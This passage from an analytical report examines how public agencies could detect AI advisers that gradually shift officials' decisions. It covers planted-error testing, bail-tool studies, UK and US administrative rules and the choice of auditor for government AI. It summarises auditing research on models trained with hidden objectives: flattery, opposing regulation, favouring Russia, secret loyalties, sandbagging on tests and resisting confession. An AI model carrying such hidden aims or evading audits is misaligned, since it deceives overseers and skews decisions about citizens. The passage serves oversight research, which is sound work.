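The estimate is rough even if the assumption is true. A catch rate of 10 in 40 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be from 11% to 39%. That range implies between about 16 and 53 real tilts, before allowing for chance in how many real ones staff found.

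The bigger difficulty is that seeding gives an accurate estimate only if real and planted tilts are equally easy to spot, and the evidence suggests they often aren't. If airport officers found 90% of planted images and 79% of real weapons, seeding would underestimate the number of weapons by about 12%. The underestimate could be much larger for AI advice. Suppose the planted tilts resemble the largest errors in Dong and colleagues' experiment, which people caught 55% of the time, and the real ones resemble the smallest, which they caught 29% of the time. An estimate of 24 tilts would then mean there were really about 46. If testers made their tilts subtler than the real ones, the estimate would be too high.

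Frequent planting can also make staff more alert. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and airports show screeners fake weapons partly to counter this. Staff who know that the agency has planted 40 tilts will search harder than in an ordinary year.

The agency could copy its planted tilts from real ones, such as a lean it measured in an old version of the adviser. This should make them more realistic, but the agency can copy only tilts that somebody has already found, which are probably the ones that are easier to find. Planting tilts of several sizes and reporting a catch rate for each would also help. If staff catch 8 of 10 large tilts and none of 10 small ones, the agency can estimate the number of large real tilts but has learned almost nothing about the number of small ones. It should then say so instead of publishing a single total.

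### Deceiving staff

Testers should keep planted errors out of decisions about real people. Airports can test officers on real bags because the software removes the false weapon from the image before the officer finishes. Planted errors that gradually skewed decisions on live claims would pay some people the wrong amount for weeks before anyone corrected it, so closed or invented claims are much safer.

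Even practice claims carry some risk. In the experiments described earlier, people who had worked with a biased adviser kept its bias when they judged cases alone. Officers who spend 12 weeks with overly generous advice might become too generous in their real work. The office should watch their real decisions during the test, end the test if approvals start to rise, and show officers afterwards which recommendations the testers changed.

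The deception is easier to justify if staff have agreed to it in general terms. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that their study involved some deception and promised to explain it at the end. An employer could announce that it will plant errors at some point each year, without giving dates. The warning would probably make staff somewhat more careful, so the test would overstate their usual vigilance. That seems acceptable, and the finding is stronger if they miss a tilt despite the warning.

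The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts some deception of this kind. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" among the options for organisations that use AI, in which they give deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI, to check that her review is meaningful.

A few planted errors are too few to judge an individual officer, so the results are a poor basis for discipline. European airports must retrain officers who score too low on planted images, and some reward or penalise people for their scores, but reliable individual scores require many images. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 images per person to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. That is enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 when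 the results have consequences for individuals, which took 214 images on average. Punishing officers would make even less sense in a slow-tilt test, because no single claim contains a mistake for them to find.

### Looking for an objective planted in a model

Researchers use planted faults to test auditing methods as well as staff. They give an AI model a hidden objective, such as favouring one country's interests, and see whether auditors can find it without being told what it is.

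*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to get high scores in ways its makers hadn't intended. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, seeing only the models' answers was not enough for auditors to identify which models were deliberately doing badly on tests.

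Four teams are too few to compare auditing methods, and people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

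The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI system to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and it worked without access to the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

Tools that read or altered those internals gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier models, but lowered it by about 4 points on the models that most firmly resisted admitting their behaviour. One tool meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3% across all the models, partly because it led them to confess to faults they didn't have. Access to internals did help in some cases. In one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with a tool that described the model's internals in words, but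 it found the behaviour in 15 with the best tools that lacked such access.

A benefits office that buys its adviser from a supplier rarely has access to the internals, so these results are mildly encouraging. But a successful run could include nine wrong guesses alongside the right one, and the office would have to investigate all ten. Every model in AuditBench also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a harmless model.

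Researchers should also check that the fault they planted is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. It then tested a new detection method on those seven, which worked on all of them. An auditor who finds nothing in a model that hardly shows the behaviour may not be at fault. Testers in a benefits office should likewise confirm that the altered recommendations reached the officers' screens before counting them as missed.

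### When real faults are rare

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether AI judges could detect hidden intentions in answers, such as promoting a product or exaggerating how many people agree with a claim. They produced 4,000 prompts covering ten kinds of hidden intention. Half of the answers contained the intention, and the other half were harmless. The judges read one answer at a time, sometimes with a description of the intention to look for and sometimes with only a general instruction to look for manipulation.

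| Judge | Told what to look for: missed | Told what to look for: false alarms | Not told: missed | Not told: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

These judges are no longer the latest models, but GPT-5.4 was not clearly better. Without a description, GPT-5.4 missed 27% and raised false alarms on 10%. The manipulation was also fairly obvious, so subtler cases would presumably be harder to detect.

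A false-alarm rate of 10% may sound tolerable, but it causes serious trouble when real faults are rare. Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden tilt, and that an audit detects 80% of tilted models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not tilted | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alarms are real, or 7 to 8 in every 100. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a tilt, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

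$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

To make half the alarms real, the auditor would have to cut false alarms from 10% to about 0.8%. Raising detection from 80% to 100% would help far less, since only about 9 in 100 alarms would then be real.

An alarm is still worth following up, because it raises the chance of a tilt from 1% to 7.5%. A second test of the 107 flagged models, with the same error rates, will flag about 6 of the 8 tilted ones and 10 of the 99 others, so nearly two in five of the remaining alarms will be real. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. A harmless model with an unusually confident style might set off both. Checking the flagged models with altered questions would be better than asking a similar judge again.

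Srivastav and colleagues' error rates apply to single answers, but an auditor can collect thousands of answers from one model. Suppose a tilted model manipulates its users in 5% of answers, and the judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The judge will then flag 13.5% of the tilted model's answers and 10% of a harmless model's. Most of the flagged answers will not be manipulative, so reading them one at a time would be discouraging. But with 2,000 answers from each model, the difference of 3.5 points is more than three standard errors. The auditor would need a comparison model that she had good reason to think harmless, and whose ordinary answers the judge flagged equally often.

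## When influence is a fault, and who should look for it

Even if the benefits office establishes that its adviser caused the whole rise in approvals from 60% to 66%, it still has to decide whether that influence is a fault. The answer depends on whether decisions got better, whether anyone with authority chose the change, and whether the office could reverse it. Decisions can improve without anyone having chosen the change, or get worse because of a change that a minister chose.

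### The case for welcoming influence

People often do worse when they go against an adviser. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A points-based tool there predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends, and recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

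An override can mean that a judge disagrees with the tool about who is risky, or only that she wants to release more or fewer people. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16% of those she releases commit misconduct. The tool would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 14% of those 80 would have committed misconduct, the judge chose worse than the tool. Her strictness can't explain the difference, because both release the same number of people.

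However, the judge detained some of the tool's 80, so nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because defendants went to whichever judge was on duty, which made the assignment close to random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the misconduct rate among those they released should be close to the rate for all low-scoring defendants, including those whom stricter judges detained. For each of a range of scores, the researchers plotted judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the defendants they released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

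The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool (standard error 6 percentage points). About 69% did worse than random selection would have, though that estimate is much less certain (standard error 14 points). On average, the judges' choices added 2.4 points to the misconduct rate. The result was similar when the researchers counted only new violent offences, so it probably didn't arise because judges ignored missed court dates to concentrate on serious crime.

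The other 10% did better than the tool. These judges overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience and politics, though they were less likely to be former police officers. Both groups also used the facts in the tool's formula in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the tool didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate showed no clear change.

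The estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to reliably identify the better ones and let only them override the tool. Some of the apparent errors may also come from money bail. Angelova and colleagues counted a defendant as detained if he couldn't pay, so a judge who set the same bail for two defendants could release the riskier one because that defendant had more savings. The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often and did particularly badly when they used it.

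This is strong evidence that people can make better decisions by following an adviser more often. But growing influence may not help, since the judge in Dane County showed no detectable improvement with a similar tool. Officers might also give up their best overrides first. An officer who is short of time may stop asking claimants about things that aren't in the file, but keep reacting to last week's fraud story.

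The comparison also can't show how many people a court should release, because it holds the release rate fixed. The benefits office has mainly changed how many claims it approves. An adviser could rank claims perfectly from strongest to weakest and still recommend approving 60%, 66% or 90% of them.

### What accuracy leaves out

Bail suits this kind of study because judges in that city may lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, but their tools often cover only some of them. A judge who gives a seriously ill offender a shorter sentence than a reoffending score suggests may be showing mercy, which the score doesn't measure, rather than making a bad prediction.

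Many policy choices have no agreed right answer. Suppose the law grants benefits to people whose condition "severely" limits their work. A doctor can establish that a claimant can stand for only 20 minutes, but not whether that limit is severe. Somebody has to decide the threshold, and an adviser that gradually shifts it for every officer is changing policy, even if all its medical facts are correct.

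Public law also limits who may make official decisions. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) explains two rules of UK administrative law. When Parliament gives a power to a minister, only the minister or the department's employees may use it, unless the legislation allows them to delegate it. Officials also must not "fetter" their discretion, for example by following a departmental policy without thinking about the case in front of them. The paper concludes that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks these rules. An official who relies on an in-house tool this way fetters her discretion, and one who relies on an outside supplier's tool may be handing her discretion to a software company.

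These rules apply even if the algorithm makes better decisions. Zerilli and colleagues also advise that when a system performs substantially better than people at part of a task, its users should effectively be unable to interfere with it. An official who followed that advice could be acting unlawfully. The legislature can avoid this conflict by saying openly that software may decide that part, such as the arithmetic of a claimant's income, and leaving the rest to officials.

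However, the rule against fettering seems a poor fit for slow drift. An officer who follows every recommendation without opening the file has plainly given up her discretion. But an officer who reads each file carefully is still exercising her discretion, even if she applies a standard she absorbed from the adviser over five years, and a court would probably find nothing wrong with her decisions.

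Release rates among the bail judges ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, and no legislature chose that spread. A defender of AI advice could therefore argue that nobody authorised officials' old standards either. This is a good reason not to treat the decisions people made before the adviser as correct, but a weaker reason to accept an unplanned shift, because anyone who compared the judges could see their differences. If one adviser moves every judge by the same amount, comparing them won't reveal the shift.

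### Three hard cases

Suppose the adviser finds medical reports that officers used to overlook, and approvals rise by 3 percentage points. Independent doctors check a sample and agree that the extra claimants meet the legal test. Although no manager chose this rise, the office is now applying the legislature's test more accurately. Reversing the change would mean refusing 30 people a month who qualify. The office should keep the change and warn whoever sets the budget about the extra approvals.

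If the 3 points came instead from a softer reading of "severe", doctors couldn't settle the matter. The officials entitled to choose that reading haven't done so, though it may well be kinder and many people may prefer it. The office should show the officials the figures and some typical claims, and let them adopt or reject the new standard.

In another office, managers deliberately raise the cut-off for approval from an estimated risk of 20% to 40% and tell nobody. This resembles the US immigration detention tool, which stopped recommending release because its owner wanted it to. The managers may have had the authority to set the cut-off, but an officer who sees "approve" will probably assume that the claimant looks safer, when the managers are actually accepting more risk. Officers, claimants and the legislature can't object to a policy they don't know about.

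Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the exact cut-off of a fraud detector would help people stay just below it. The agency could still publish the date and direction of each change and give the details to an auditor. Managers shouldn't use the adviser to introduce a new policy that they would be unwilling to announce in a memo.

The hardest case is when staff approve of the change because the adviser changed their standards. In year five, officers look at refusals from before they had the adviser and find them harsh. Their opinion is weak evidence that the new standard is better, because they are using that standard to judge the old one. But it isn't evidence that the new standard is worse, since people who had learned something true about chronic pain would also regret their old refusals.

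The officers' reasons may help distinguish these possibilities. The office could give people who have never used the adviser a sample of claims, each with the old decision, the new one and the reasons for both, without saying which decision is newer. If the reasons for the new decisions persuade them, the case for the new standard doesn't depend on years of exposure to the adviser. If they prefer the old decisions, the office should be much more suspicious of its staff's approval. The test is imperfect because outsiders have standards of their own, and suitable people will become harder to find as more offices adopt AI.

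Managers can always switch the adviser off, but this may protect them less than they expect. In the earlier example, most of the adviser's influence remained when the office hid the advice. To reverse the remaining influence, the office would have to retrain its staff with claims decided before the adviser arrived, so it must have kept those claims. It should keep them even if everyone likes the change, because the next version of the adviser may make decisions worse.

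### Who is in a position to look

| Who looks | What they can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Claims, decisions and staff; it can also withhold advice at random | Managers may like the direction of the drift |
| The supplier | Model versions, and often the questions that users ask | It rarely sees final decisions, and it has a product to sell |
| An outside auditor | Whatever a contract or a law gives it access to | The organisation under audit may control the access and the fee |
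| A court | One claimant's file, and other records if it orders their release | Somebody has to bring a case |
| A legislature's audit body | Records from many agencies | It can be slow, and it needs the legislature's support |

The agency has the best information, because only it can compare decisions made with and without the advice, but it may have reasons not to look for drift. A government that wants to cut spending will quickly investigate a rise in approvals, but may be content to leave a fall unexplained. People who benefit from a drift shouldn't decide whether to look for it, so an agency should commit to regular checks before anyone knows which way its decisions are going.

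A supplier can run the same claims through every version of its model, but an agency shouldn't rely on the supplier's own test results. Federal guidance encourages agencies to check that suppliers aren't training their systems on the test data, which would make an adviser look better than it is.

Courts can give the strongest remedies. In Australia, they found the Robodebt scheme unlawful. Its algorithm calculated what welfare recipients supposedly owed by a faulty method of averaging income, and the government had to compensate many of them. Those recipients knew that the government was demanding money, but if decisions drifted slowly towards refusal, a claimant would see only a plausible letter about her own borderline claim. Zerilli and colleagues found that automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of the six countries they studied, including Australia and the US, though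 they expect more lawsuits about public-sector algorithms.

### Whether a government can audit its own AI

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think tank's commentary from August 2026, makes the case for an auditor outside the executive branch of the US government. Its concern is a "secret loyalty", meaning that somebody has trained a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests whenever it can. The argument goes roughly like this:

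1. Officials in every branch use the same few models to research and draft, so a small lean could affect a great many decisions.
2. The executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but not for loyalty to itself.
3. It also has power over the companies. It awards them contracts, including four Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, and controls export licences for chips and much of antitrust enforcement.
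4. A company that depends on the government may try to please it without receiving any order.
5. So the executive shouldn't be the only one checking the models.

The Foundation wants Congress to give the job to GAO, which already audits federal agencies for Congress, or to a new body with similar independence. The auditor would have a legal right to test the models and would report to Congress. Until then, independent researchers could start with the commercial models that congressional offices already use. Companies might welcome such testing, because a company under pressure to add a hidden loyalty could truthfully answer that an auditor would find it.

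That last point is optimistic, because auditors often miss hidden behaviour. The Foundation itself says that auditors in one exercise succeeded only when they had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) and training data. The AuditBench results are somewhat more encouraging for auditors without that access, but even the best tool often failed.

The commentary's argument rests mostly on incentives. It gives no example of an administration planting such a loyalty, and its main precedent is the pressure Biden officials put on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

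The best reply is that an auditor under Congress would have incentives too. The Foundation warns that access for checking a model can also be used to shape it, and that applies equally to access controlled by a congressional majority. The executive branch is also less united than the argument implies, since it includes career staff and inspectors general, and a new president has a strong reason to expose a model that favours their predecessor.

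I find this reply only partly convincing as a defence of leaving the work to the executive.

A new president may arrive years too late, and inspectors general can lose their jobs. But the reply is right that moving the whole task to GAO wouldn't be enough. Several auditors who answer to different people would be harder to capture than any one of them. The auditors would still need the agencies' cooperation to find out how much of a model's tilt reaches decisions. An agency could run the holdout and keep the records, while an outside body chose the method in advance and published the results.

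### What the rules on human oversight require

The EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act names automation bias as something they should remain aware of. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the systems operate. Suppliers must collect data on each system's performance throughout its life.

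The Act therefore requires monitoring over time, but mainly of the system. It doesn't require anyone to measure whether the overseers agree with the system more each year, or how they would decide without it. An office might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a training course, but faulty advice still misled the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

Technical standards could fill this gap. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the law presumes that a system complies if it meets the official European standards. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because these standards were delayed. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. A standard on human oversight could still require a small holdout, or first judgements on a sample of cases.

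The White House budget office (OMB) set the current US federal rules in April 2025. According to the National Law Review's summary, agencies using "high-impact" AI must have processes to evaluate the system's ongoing performance and effectiveness, assess its impacts before and throughout its use, and offer people remedies or appeals. An agency could count a gradual shift in its officials' decisions as an impact, or it could check only the adviser's accuracy.

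Kupor's memo adds some useful checks for hiring. Agencies should test accuracy on samples, especially for decisions that would remove an applicant from consideration. When AI recommends against someone, the official shouldn't merely repeat the AI's reasons, and she must record her own conclusion in the file. Even for uses that aren't high-impact, agencies must periodically verify five things, including that rankings apply the legal preference for veterans and that each hiring action can be audited. The five don't include whether officials' decisions have moved towards the AI's recommendations.

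The records needed to find out may also disappear. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. Even when it does create records, agencies may be able to destroy some once they no longer need them.

Drift can affect whether the stricter US rules apply. An agency may initially classify its AI as not high-impact because officials independently review every file, but that reason no longer holds if they are merely approving the AI's output three years later. OMB's rules allow the agency's chief AI officer to reconsider the decision at any time, but to know that she should, she would have to measure how officials' reliance on the AI had changed.
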